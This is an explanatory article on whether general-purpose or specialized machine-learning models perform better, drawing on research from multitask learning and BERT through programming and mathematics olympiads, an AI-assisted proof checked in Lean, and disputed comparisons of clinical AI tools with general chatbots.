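# General-purpose and specialized systems in machine learning: what the record shows

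## What generality and specialization mean in machine learning

Machine learning is the practice of building software by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules by hand. Some of these systems do a single job, such as playing chess or predicting the shape of a protein. Others, including the large language models behind today's chatbots, translate, write programs and answer medical questions with one set of learned numbers. Companies deciding what to build or buy face the question of whether the record so far favors one system that does many things or many systems that each do one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has raised a related, longer-run question about whether competing digital minds would end up as assemblies of specialized modules.

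A *generalist* is a single trained model used for many kinds of task. A *specialist* is a whole model trained or tuned for one task or domain. People also call a model "general" because of its training data or internal structure, so a model can be general in one sense but not in another.

### How training works

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its *weights*, or parameters, and a "7B" model has seven billion of them. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time so as to lower the *loss*, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right ones. Language models mostly learn by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one), and their loss over a text is

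$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{s} \log p(x_s \mid x_{<s})$$

where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, given everything before it. A model that put probability 1 on every actual token would have a loss of zero. Nothing in the formula mentions medicine or French. The choice of text determines what the model picks up.

*Pretraining* is the first and broadest stage of training, usually on an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. Developers call the result a *foundation model* if they mean to adapt it to many tasks. Post-training follows. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces outputs, a scoring procedure rates them, and training adjusts the weights to make highly rated outputs more likely.

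Training on one task can improve a model's performance on another, which researchers call *positive transfer*, or worsen it, which they call *interference* or *negative transfer*. Much of the argument over generalist systems is about which effect is larger, and when.

Two techniques complicate the distinction between one model and many. *Distillation* trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. A *mixture of experts* is a model in which a router sends each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, so most of the weights are unused for any given token.

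### Three things "general" can mean

A model can be general because its training data cover many subjects, because it uses the same weights for many tasks, or because people put it to many uses. All three tend to be true of an ordinary chatbot, but other systems can be general in only one or two of these ways.

TranslateGemma, from Google's translation research team, is a specialized translation system built on a general-purpose model. According to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), the team fine-tuned Gemma 3, a foundation model, mainly on pairs of translated texts, then applied reinforcement learning with rewards that included automatic translation scores. The team made 30% of the fine-tuning data generic instructions to keep the model from fitting too tightly to translation. The tuned models could still translate text inside photographs, although the tuning used no images.

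A system can also be broad without its abilities sharing much. In *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) sorted a large web corpus into 16 clusters by meaning, trained one model on the whole corpus for a while, then made 16 copies and trained each on its own cluster. A router reads the opening of a new document and sends the whole document to the copy with the nearest cluster. The combined system has broad training data and broad uses, but its copies share only a starting point, and after the split an improvement in one doesn't reach the others. Such a system is low in *integration*, the degree to which abilities share the same weights and the same working state (the intermediate numbers a network computes while handling an input), regardless of how many abilities there are.

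People also use general models for a single job. To make training data for TranslateGemma, Google's team had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model, produce 128 candidate translations of each selected passage, and kept the best-scoring ones. Tencent's Hunyuan team, in *Hy-MT3* (2026), used two general models only to grade translations. Instructions narrowed these models to one task, and a new prompt can undo that, whereas TranslateGemma's specialization is in its weights and would take more training to undo.

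A claim that generalists are winning can be true of the data models are trained on but not of how they are used. TranslateGemma, for example, is evidence for broad pretraining in the first sense and for specialized models in the second.

### From one model per task to one model for many

The idea that tasks might help each other is older than any of these systems. In *Multitask Learning*, Caruana (1997) compared the standard practice of the time, a separate small network for each task, with a single network that had one output per task and a shared middle layer. One experiment used simulated road images, each reduced to a single line of 32 pixels. The main task was to predict the steering direction, and eight additional tasks included predicting the number of lanes and the position of the road's left edge. Both setups trained on the same images. The shared network's steering error was 15.9%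 lower than that of the best single-task network and 27.7% lower than the single-task average. Among the other tasks, locating the centerline barely improved, and judging the brightness of the roadside got slightly worse, though within the noise.

Another of Caruana's experiments used extra tasks to train a network on information that a single-task network could not use. Hospitals run many of the most useful tests for pneumonia risk only after admitting the patient, so a program that helps decide on admission cannot use the results as inputs, but it can learn to predict them as extra outputs during training. Adding 35 such lab results lowered the error in identifying low-risk patients, although only some of the reductions were statistically significant. In all these experiments, Caruana ignored how much computation the training required, which was reasonable for networks with a few dozen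 hidden units but no longer is.

Language processing changed later. Well into the 2010s, researchers typically fed learned word representations into an architecture they had designed for a particular task. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) proposed replacing many of those designs with one pretrained network. They pretrained it by selecting 15% of the word pieces in a text, hiding most of those, and training the network to recover the originals from the words on both sides. To adapt it to a task, they added one output layer and fine-tuned the network, which took at most an hour on a single one of Google's cloud AI processors. The leading score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, rose from 72.8 to 80.5. (The earlier score came from OpenAI's first GPT, which was also pretrained, so the gain over the older designs was, if anything, larger.) Each task still had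 its own fine-tuned copy, so in practice people ran a set of specialized models built from a general one.

A year later Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, gave every task the same form, text in and text out. Their model, T5, received inputs such as "translate English to German: That is good." and learned to output "Das ist gut." The common format made it easy to test whether training on all the tasks at once could replace separate fine-tuning. With the number of training steps held equal, training on the mixture mostly did worse, scoring 81.42 on GLUE against 83.28 for pretraining followed by separate fine-tuning, and 67.30 against 71.36 on the harder SuperGLUE. Summarization scores were tied, and translation into Romanian was slightly better. But when the team trained on the mixture first and spent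 the last third of the steps on each task separately, the GLUE score rose to 83.11. That suggests the lower scores came largely from the compromise among tasks in one mixture, and that training on the mixture did no lasting damage to what the model had learned.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, and tested it without fine-tuning it for each task. They specified a task by putting an instruction or worked examples, typically 10 to 100 of them, into the input. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 71.2% correctly, compared with 68.0% for the best fine-tuned system, which also used a document search. On Natural Questions, which depends more on fine detail from Wikipedia, GPT-3 scored only 29.9%, compared with 44.5% for the same fine-tuned system. GPT-3 did not beat specialized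 systems on every test, but researchers could now run the same weights on all of these tests and get respectable results on many of them.

### What the bitter lesson covers

People who expect general-purpose systems to win often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a two-page essay by a leading reinforcement learning researcher, whose thesis is that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Sutton argues that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps for a time, but as computation gets cheaper, methods that can use more of it overtake these programs. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people play. Search and self-play succeeded in computer Go some 20 years later. Statistical learning also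 displaced hand-built models of the vocal tract in speech recognition and of edges in computer vision.

Each of these examples is a system for one kind of job. In the essay, "general" describes the method, search or learning, so a chess program that uses a general method is still specialized for chess. The lesson is a strong reason to favor general methods over hand-coded expertise, but it gives no guidance on whether to train one network for many jobs or a separate network for each. Neither do the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method beats another when averaged over every conceivable problem.

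Data does provide an indirect link, though, because a learning method can use more computation only if it has enough to learn from. Grangier, Katharopoulos and colleagues (2024) point out in *Need a Small Specialized Language Model?* that some applications cannot afford to collect more than a few million tokens of their own text, where a million tokens is about ten books. A model trained on that text alone soon memorizes it. Adding broad text is the obvious way to use more computation, which favors general pretraining. It need not favor general use, since a developer can still fine-tune the resulting model for one job. Go does not have this constraint, because a program that plays itself can generate as many games as the available computation allows.

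### What a fair comparison holds equal

A comparison isolates the effect of specialization only if both sides have the same training data, training compute, model size and running cost, and few comparisons meet these conditions. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialized models in the age of foundation models, audits the twelve comparisons it relies on most. Only four of the twelve control or report compute. In four of the twelve, one side had information or pretraining data that the other lacked, and the original study either did not control for this or did not fully disclose it.

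*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) compares a very large scientific generalist with a biology specialist trained on the same underlying dataset, which the generalist's developers had only reworded for fluency. The generalist scored 78.14 in predicting protein fluorescence, and the specialist scored 2.57. The developers attribute the gap to a synergy between general and specialized abilities. But their model was also larger, so even with the same underlying data, the comparison cannot separate the effect of breadth from that of size.

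Training compute depends on model size and is commonly approximated as $C \approx 6ND$ for $N$ weights and $D$ tokens, so on a fixed budget a model with half the weights can train on twice the text. In *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025) compared general and specialized training at the same model size and compute. They continued the training of general Qwen2.5 models on 58.7 billion tokens of Portuguese web text, either in one pass over a general corpus or in seven passes over a subset about law, medicine or accounting. The specialized models did better on professional exams in their own field at every size from 1.5B to 14B, although the researchers had expected the benefit of specializing to shrink in bigger models, which have room for everything.

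Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, seem to contradict this. They compared seven medical language models made by other teams with the exact base models they were built from, picking the best prompt for each model separately. When the models were given three worked examples, the medical version did significantly better in 12.1% of cases and significantly worse in 38.2%, with the rest tied. They also found that using one fixed prompt for both models, a common shortcut, makes medical training look more useful than it is. However, Jeong and colleagues compared extra medical training with none, whereas Malaquias Junior and colleagues compared two ways of using the same extra compute, in a language where they expected specialization to show up strongly.

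Even "model size" is ambiguous. Seto and colleagues found that a system split into 16 models of 2.7B weights each beat a single 6.7B model by 0.6% on question-answering tests, at equal training compute. Any one document passes through only 2.7B weights, so the split system takes less compute to run, but its owner has to store about 43B. The single model did better when the training budget was small.

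Using more computation can reverse the ranking of specialized and general-purpose models. In *Hy-MT3*, when every model answers directly, Tencent's translation specialist averages 88.50 on a 100-point scale and the best generalist averages 88.02. When the generalists write out their reasoning first, which takes far more computation, several score above 90. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scores highest, at 94.09, but it was also one of the two graders. On a second measure, with a different grader, its lead over the specialist shrinks to less than a point.

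The choice of metric needs just as much scrutiny when the specialized model wins. The 12B TranslateGemma beat the untuned 27B Gemma 3 by 3.60 to 4.04 on an automatic error score where lower is better, but Google's team had used a version of that score as a reward in training. TranslateGemma won by less on a second automatic score that was not used in training. When professional translators marked errors by hand in ten language pairs, the 12B model was ahead in two, level in one and behind in seven.

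The better choice can also depend on how much a model will be used, because it is trained once but takes compute every time it runs. *Multimodality as Supervision* (2026) describes small vision models, each trained for the place where it will operate, that can outperform generalists that take four times as much compute to run. With enough use, this saving exceeds the extra compute spent on training. The number of domains matters as well. Grangier and colleagues could train a small language model from scratch for one domain, using general text resampled to resemble that domain, in up to 130 hours of processor time. Or they could pretrain one small general model for up to 530 hours and fine-tune it for each domain in half an hour or less. The model trained from scratch for a domain predicted that domain's text better. By these figures, training a separate model for each domain also takes less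 total processor time for up to four domains, but more for five or more.

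## Programming and mathematics contests: from purpose-built systems to general models

Contests are useful for comparing specialized and general systems because the problems are new each year and the scoring leaves little room for judgment. One company ran both a specialized system and a later general model on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming competition for school students. The contest had six problems worth 100 points each, and each problem was divided into subtasks scored separately. Contestants had ten hours in total and could make up to 50 submissions per problem, with only their best result on each subtask counting.

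### How o3 replaced a hand-built strategy

OpenAI built its specialized system, o1-ioi, from o1, the company's first *reasoning model*. A reasoning model is a language model trained with reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of thought before answering. According to OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the team continued o1's reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems, then designed a procedure, based on the olympiad's rules, for choosing which solutions to submit.

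1. The team wrote a separate prompt for each subtask, deleting everything about the other subtasks, and drew 10,000 candidate programs from o1-ioi for each one.
2. o1-ioi wrote small programs that produce random test inputs, and others that check whether an input obeys the subtask's limits. The procedure kept 256 inputs per subtask, each of which had passed at least 75% of the checks.
3. The procedure ran every candidate on those inputs and put candidates with identical outputs into one cluster, since submitting two programs that behave alike would probably waste a submission.
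4. Each candidate's score combined a learned estimate of quality with penalties for errors on the generated inputs and for failing the problem's public tests. A cluster's score was its members' average, minus a penalty for each submission already made from it. The team set the penalties by simulating earlier olympiads.
5. The procedure then submitted up to 50 programs per problem. It cycled through the subtasks, hardest first, and took the best program from the best cluster each time. Once it had solved a subtask, it threw out candidates for larger subtasks that disagreed with the solution on the smaller one's inputs.

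During the contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points, placing it in the 49th percentile. Fifty submissions picked at random would have averaged 156. OpenAI also tested it with a limit of 10,000 submissions per problem, and it scored 362.14 without any selection, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. So the model was already writing programs good enough for a gold medal, but the selection procedure was leaving many of them out.

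OpenAI later ran o3, a general reasoning model trained with more reinforcement learning, on the same six problems. o3 received each full problem in a single prompt. The team sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation, staying within the official submission limit. These scored 395.64, well above the gold threshold, with at most about a tenth as many samples as the earlier system used.

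Some of the discarded steps reappeared in o3's own reasoning. When a solution was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second program that solved the problem by brute force, ran both programs on small random inputs and compared the outputs. This behavior emerged during reinforcement learning without anyone designing it. It served much the same purpose as o1-ioi's generated tests, but o3 could still fix its program after the check, while o1-ioi's selection procedure could only choose among finished programs. o3 did not need the problems split into subtasks. People still set the rule for choosing submissions, but it was far simpler than o1-ioi's.

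The comparison doesn't hold training equal, so we can't use it to tell how much o3 would have gained from the same specialization. o3 had more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi, the version of o3 that OpenAI ran on the olympiad had seen newer data, and its training presumably included plenty of programming problems. Ratings on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, give a better idea of the size of the gains. o1's rating was 1673. Extra training on code raised it to 1807, and the full selection procedure raised it to 2214, for a total gain of 541 points, about three quarters of it from the procedure. An early version of o3 reached 2724 without the procedure, 510 points higher than the specialized o1.

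The general model's gains also extended to work where the procedure was of little use. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects, o3 scored 22.8 percentage points higher than o1. OpenAI used no special strategy for either model on this test.

### What specialization still added in 2025 and 2026

Hand-built selection continued to help other models. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, applied a method much like o1-ioi's to gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight general model. They generated 5,000 programs for each subtask of the 2025 olympiad and clustered them by behavior. Then they had the model compare pairs of programs from different clusters, and ranked the clusters by their wins. With 50 submissions per problem, this method scored 446.75, enough for gold, while choosing programs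 at random scored 300.10. Choosing the programs with the longest reasoning, which is close to OpenAI's rule for o3, scored only 277.36. That rule's success with o3 evidently depended on something about o3, perhaps the extra computation it spends on checking.

The same group, at the chip company NVIDIA, then specialized the models themselves. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) collected 22,000 contest problems and had the general model DeepSeek-V4-Flash write out its reasoning and solutions. They then fine-tuned two of NVIDIA's models on the results, a form of distillation. The smaller model, Nano, has 30 billion weights and uses 3 billion for each token, while Ultra has 550 billion and uses 55 billion. The group also trained Nano with reinforcement learning on code, which was too expensive to repeat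 for Ultra.

The group also added a five-round procedure called GenCorrect. In each round the model writes up to 200 programs for a problem, and the procedure submits 10 that differ from one another. The next round's prompt includes some of the earlier programs and their scores. Unlike o1-ioi's procedure, GenCorrect presents all the subtasks together and lets the model choose which to work on. The average scores on the 2025 olympiad, where gold required 438.3 points, rose as follows.

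| Stage (points out of 600) | Nano | Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one attempt | 130 | 273 |
| After fine-tuning on contest problems, one attempt | 280 | 304 |
| After reinforcement learning on code, one attempt | 291 | not tried |
| With five rounds of GenCorrect | 468 | 502 |

Fine-tuning more than doubled Nano's score but raised Ultra's by only about a tenth. The specialized Nano did better on one attempt than the original Ultra, which uses about 18 times as many weights per token, so specialization can make up for a large difference in size. It did not make up for Nano and Ultra starting out weaker than the best general models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the teacher, averaged 55.3% of the available points on one attempt, compared with 48.5% for the specialized Nano and 50.7% for the specialized Ultra. GLM-5.2, a general model from another Chinese developer, averaged 66.0% without any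 tuning by NVIDIA. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a second collection of contest problems, both specialized models scored higher than their teacher but not GLM-5.2.

Ultra scored its 304 points without code-specific reinforcement learning, but it had trained on 477,642 worked examples of contest programming. It also started from a version that had already been through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

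GenCorrect adds by far the most, nearly 200 points for Ultra. Much of that gain comes from having more attempts. When Ficek and colleagues let Ultra make 200 independent attempts per problem and counted the best result on every subtask, it scored 505. GenCorrect got almost the same score with 50 submissions, although it could generate up to 1,000 programs.

For the 2026 olympiad, the group built a version for that contest alone, using the 2025 problems for practice. They switched the teacher to GLM-5.2, which raised Ultra's average on one attempt to 59.4%. Storing the weights at lower precision then lowered that average by 6.6 percentage points but made the model 3.7 times as fast. In the last round, they generated 1,000 programs instead of 200 and chose among them with automatically generated tests, as OpenAI had done for o1-ioi. The system ran during the contest on as many as 760 graphics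 processors. It followed the contestants' time and submission limits but had no official supervision. It scored 535.4, compared with 498.27 for the best human contestant, and was the first AI system to beat every contestant on an IOI problem set.

The group later ran the standard GenCorrect procedure five times on the same problems. Scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8 and averaged 521.72. The adaptations for the live run appear to have added about 14 points, but the live score falls within the range of the five standard runs, so the real gain could be zero. Both versions used a model that NVIDIA had fine-tuned for contests, so this difference measures only the final stage of specialization. The earlier stages had clearly helped NVIDIA's own models.

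### The mathematics olympiads

The AI systems used on International Mathematical Olympiad problems went from purpose-built to general within a year. In 2024 Google DeepMind tried two purpose-built systems. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. After people translated the problems into formal language, the systems together solved four of the six and earned 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. They needed minutes for one problem and up to three days for others, while contestants work in two sessions of four and a half hours.

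In 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 points, a gold-medal score, with reasoning models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. OpenAI presented its model as a general one. Google DeepMind's version of Gemini was general in design, but the company had somewhat specialized it with extra training on mathematical problem-solving, a collection of good solutions to consult and some hints about olympiad problems.

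*RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that a language model built by the Chinese social media company RedNote achieved the first perfect score by an AI system in July 2026. Huawei announced a perfect score for its own system the same week. Only seven of the 666 human contestants matched that score, as InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) notes. According to the same article, Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, informally tested four models on the problems. Three were from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot, which make general models, and one was from Axiom Math, a startup devoted to mathematics. Das reported that all four scored the maximum 42 points. With so many systems at the maximum, the olympiad can no longer show whether specializing in mathematics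 helps.

### A general model, a number theorist and a proof checker

Working in ordinary language removes the need for translation, but someone has to read the proof to check it. That is manageable for an olympiad answer, but it was not for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released on November 20, 2026, after working on it with Claude, the company's general model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. This tightly limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

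*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that, by Alpöge's account, the argument developed from Stepanov's method, which proves a related statement about curves by using polynomials that vanish many times at the same points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repeated vanishing. The decisive idea, which Alpöge credits to Claude, was to imitate it with a long chain of theta lifts, which convert one kind of highly symmetric function into another.

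Alpöge's role was to point out the direction, according to Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026). Some other recent results needed less guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites reporting by *Quanta* that Alpöge had long, repeated exchanges with Claude, whereas most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. That summer, Claude had also produced a lesser result about the zeta function when asked to prove the whole hypothesis. Anthropic reported that Alpöge and another staff mathematician examined that finished work to understand how it related to earlier research.

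Alpöge has said that he has not yet mastered large parts of the November proof, and a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. Lean's small core program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from a fixed set of logical rules. Within a day, volunteers had checked the proof with the kernel and several other checkers, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Two separate tools also confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis as mathematicians had already stated it in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, rather than an altered version. According to Huxiu, Claude wrote one of the checkers, con-leche. That checker comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. Five days after the release, a group at Anthropic, again working with Claude, cut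 the code to about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that the shorter version also passed its checks.

Breadth of mathematical knowledge probably mattered here. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta* that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and a model that knew only one branch would have had much less to combine. But the proof is no evidence that Claude's knowledge of law or French contributed anything, because there is no equally large model trained on mathematics alone to compare it with.

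Lean's kernel is useful because it is extremely narrow. People can inspect a small program with fixed rules, and they can reimplement it independently to see whether the two versions agree. They cannot check a large neural network this way, so a more capable general model would not remove the need for the kernel.

### Removing one domain from a general model

All of these projects added training or procedures for a domain. Removing domain data is another way to test how much a general model depends on it, and the Chinese developer Moonshot did roughly that with Kimi K3.1 Pro. To limit misuse, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

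Most of the measured skill did not depend on the data that Moonshot removed. This is plausible, since breaking into a system relies heavily on ordinary programming, knowledge of networks and carrying out a long series of steps, all of which a general model learns for other reasons. It looks like a case of strong positive transfer. Still, the model's failure rate on the test doubled from 9.5% to 19%, so a developer who wanted the best hacking model would have kept the data.

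The predecessor's 33% is harder to interpret because the 48-point lead over it reflects everything Moonshot changed between the models, not just better general training. The 81% also doesn't measure what a model could do with no relevant data, since filters miss things and a good explanation of how to defend a system often reveals how to attack it. Hacking also overlaps with programming far more than most subjects do, so a model trained without data on a more isolated subject might lack most of that skill.

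## Medicine and finance: models trained for one profession against general models

Finance looked like a promising field for a specialized language model in 2023 because a company could own text that general developers lacked. Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, had an archive of financial documents going back decades. To train BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion weights, it combined 363 billion tokens from that archive with 345 billion tokens of general text. Bloomberg wanted the model to lead on financial tasks without falling behind on ordinary ones. In the company's own tests, it did better on financial tasks than the open general models of the time, including BLOOM, which had 176 billion weights.

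OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, compared its scores with those published for BloombergGPT. GPT-4 correctly answered about 76% of questions that require several steps of arithmetic on a company's financial reports, while BloombergGPT answered 43%. BloombergGPT was better at identifying the names of people and organizations in financial agreements. Together, the two sets of results suggest that training on financial text helped BloombergGPT, but not enough to make up for the much greater computation almost certainly used to train GPT-4.

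In medicine, a general model also outscored a specialized one that year. Google fine-tuned its general model PaLM 2 on medical questions to make Med-PaLM 2, which scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Microsoft researchers then got 90.2% from GPT-4 without any medical tuning, using a prompting method called Medprompt. According to *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, Medprompt finds solved questions similar to the new one and puts them in the prompt, along with reasoning the model itself has written. It then asks the question several times, with the answer choices in a different order each time, and combines the results. *OpenMedLM* reports that prompting can also outperform fine-tuning for open-source models.

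Medprompt used solved questions from a medical training set, but it put them in the prompt and did not change the model's weights. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 were also different models to begin with, so the result does not rule out that PaLM 2 benefited from its medical training.

### OpenEvidence and UpToDate against general models

By 2026, hundreds of thousands of US doctors were using AI tools designed for clinical work, according to *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026). The best known was OpenEvidence, whose maker had been valued at $12 billion. These tools usually rely on *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software finds relevant passages in a collection of guidelines and journal articles and adds them to the input of a language model, which writes an answer based on them.

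Eric Oermann of NYU Langone Health and colleagues tested whether this improves the answers in a study that *Nature Medicine* published on June 12, 2026. They compared OpenEvidence and Wolters Kluwer's UpToDate Expert AI with three general models on 500 questions from MedQA and 500 from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that OpenAI released. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the scores.

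| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 |

Claude answered three more MedQA questions correctly than OpenEvidence. The gaps on HealthBench are much larger, but a panel of three AI models graded those answers.

The third test used 100 questions that NYU physicians had asked the hospital's internal version of GPT. Three physicians from a group of twelve assessed each answer for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, without knowing which system had written it. All three general models outperformed both clinical tools, which did about as well as the AI summaries in Google's search results.

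OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the study. Its main objection was that MedQA and HealthBench are public, answers included, so a general model may have memorized them in training, a problem known as contamination. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* reproduces the company's complaint that HealthBench rewards arbitrary matters of style, with one answer losing 20% for lacking a particular email header. The journal's peer reviewers had raised a related concern, that the builders of these benchmarks share institutions and methods with the builders of the models. In response, Oermann's group added the 100 physician questions, which had never been public. Contamination therefore cannot explain the general models' win on those questions.

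Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's chief executive, told Palmer that the company had chosen not to train on the test answers, and he rejected the premise of such comparisons. Three months after the study, however, the company was advertising its own MedQA result. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that OpenEvidence's new Darwin model answered every question correctly.

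OpenEvidence said the group had not explained how it selected the physician questions, and the group published only a sample of them. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, considered these questions the most compelling part of the study. But she said in *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) that judging overall answer quality favors general models because they write more fluently. They keep this advantage even when evaluators don't know which system wrote an answer.

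OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. The company said that the researchers had asked for software access to its system for a competing medical AI, and that the study appeared after it refused. Oermann replied that the group stood by its results and had disclosed its relevant interests as the hospital and journal required. The allegation is a reason to want the study repeated independently, but it does not show an error in the scores.

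### Two studies that favored the clinical tools

Palmer reports that three days after the NYU study came out, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a second comparison. The result was a preprint by Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They took 620 questions that physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence and had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers to questions in their own field. The answers came from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the physicians did not know which system had written each answer.

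Feng and colleagues scored each system by the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence's largest advantage was in source quality, at +38.8. GPT-5.5 usually gave the shorter answer, which hurt its ratings, but OpenEvidence still scored +17.2 for accuracy when its own answer was shorter. Physicians without an OpenEvidence account also preferred it, but by a smaller margin than those with one.

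OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and about 1.2% completed the evaluation. None of the researchers were affiliated with the company, and Feng analyzed the results without knowing which system was which, so the company had little chance to influence the statistics. The choice of questions is a bigger concern, because in both studies the winning side was the one whose users had supplied the questions. Doctors had already judged these questions suitable for OpenEvidence, just as NYU's doctors had decided to put theirs to GPT.

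That is at most part of the explanation, because Feng and colleagues also used 187 HealthBench questions, and physicians still preferred OpenEvidence (+14.1 for accuracy). In the NYU study, OpenEvidence had trailed every general model on HealthBench by at least 14 points. The studies used different samples and different versions of most of the models, but a reversal this large suggests that the grading method matters a lot. HealthBench grades an answer against a fixed list of criteria, whereas Feng's physicians chose between two complete answers. Whether the grader is an AI or a physician may matter less. When Feng and colleagues had the three general models judge the same pairs, GPT-5.5 clearly favored its own answers, but the AI judges generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best.

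A group that used neither OpenEvidence's funding nor its questions also found that the clinical tools did better. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) started with 100 real written consultations in which a physician had asked a colleague in another field for advice. The researchers made ten variants of each case, and physicians rated 4,249 possible actions by how far the benefit outweighed the harm. A system could fail by recommending a harmful action or by leaving out a necessary one.

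In the July 2026 version of the study, four clinical tools, including OpenEvidence, made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases. Palmer reports a range of 8.9% to 24.6% for general models. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Most of the severe errors were omissions, and general models improved when prompted to be complete. The same prompts made the clinical tools worse, but as a group they still did better than the general models. Memorization is unlikely to explain the results, because Wu and colleagues kept some cases private and the systems' scores on the private and public cases agreed closely.

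Wu and colleagues also found a possible problem with the NYU study. OpenEvidence and UpToDate had not given Oermann's group software access, so the researchers had to type every question by hand. Whenever Wu and colleagues tested a clinical product both by hand and through software, the version they used by hand scored lower. They ran the two tests at different times, so updates may explain some of the difference, but the NYU scores could understate what the clinical tools can do.

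Nadler also criticized this study, telling Lazarus (2026), in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw*, that it was not peer-reviewed and that a rigorous method would not let companies ask for retests. He was referring to the top score of a competitor, Doximity. The differences among the four clinical tools were not statistically significant.

These studies can help a hospital choose a product, but they reveal little about whether medical training produces a better model. TechTarget notes that the clinical companies do not publish their base models or training methods, so OpenEvidence's advantage could come from a specialized model, or from a good search system and careful instructions added to a general one. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programs at a Boston research center and helped lead the NOHARM study, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes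 tricky cases to a general model.

### Images and laboratory data

Comparisons on medical images come closer to isolating the effect of training, because researchers can often test a specialized model against a general one with the same design. Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?*, did this for models that process images and text together. They paired models from the same family and of similar size, such as Google's Gemma 3 and its medical version, MedGemma. They tested 18 models on 12 public datasets of X-rays, tissue slides, skin photographs and eye scans.

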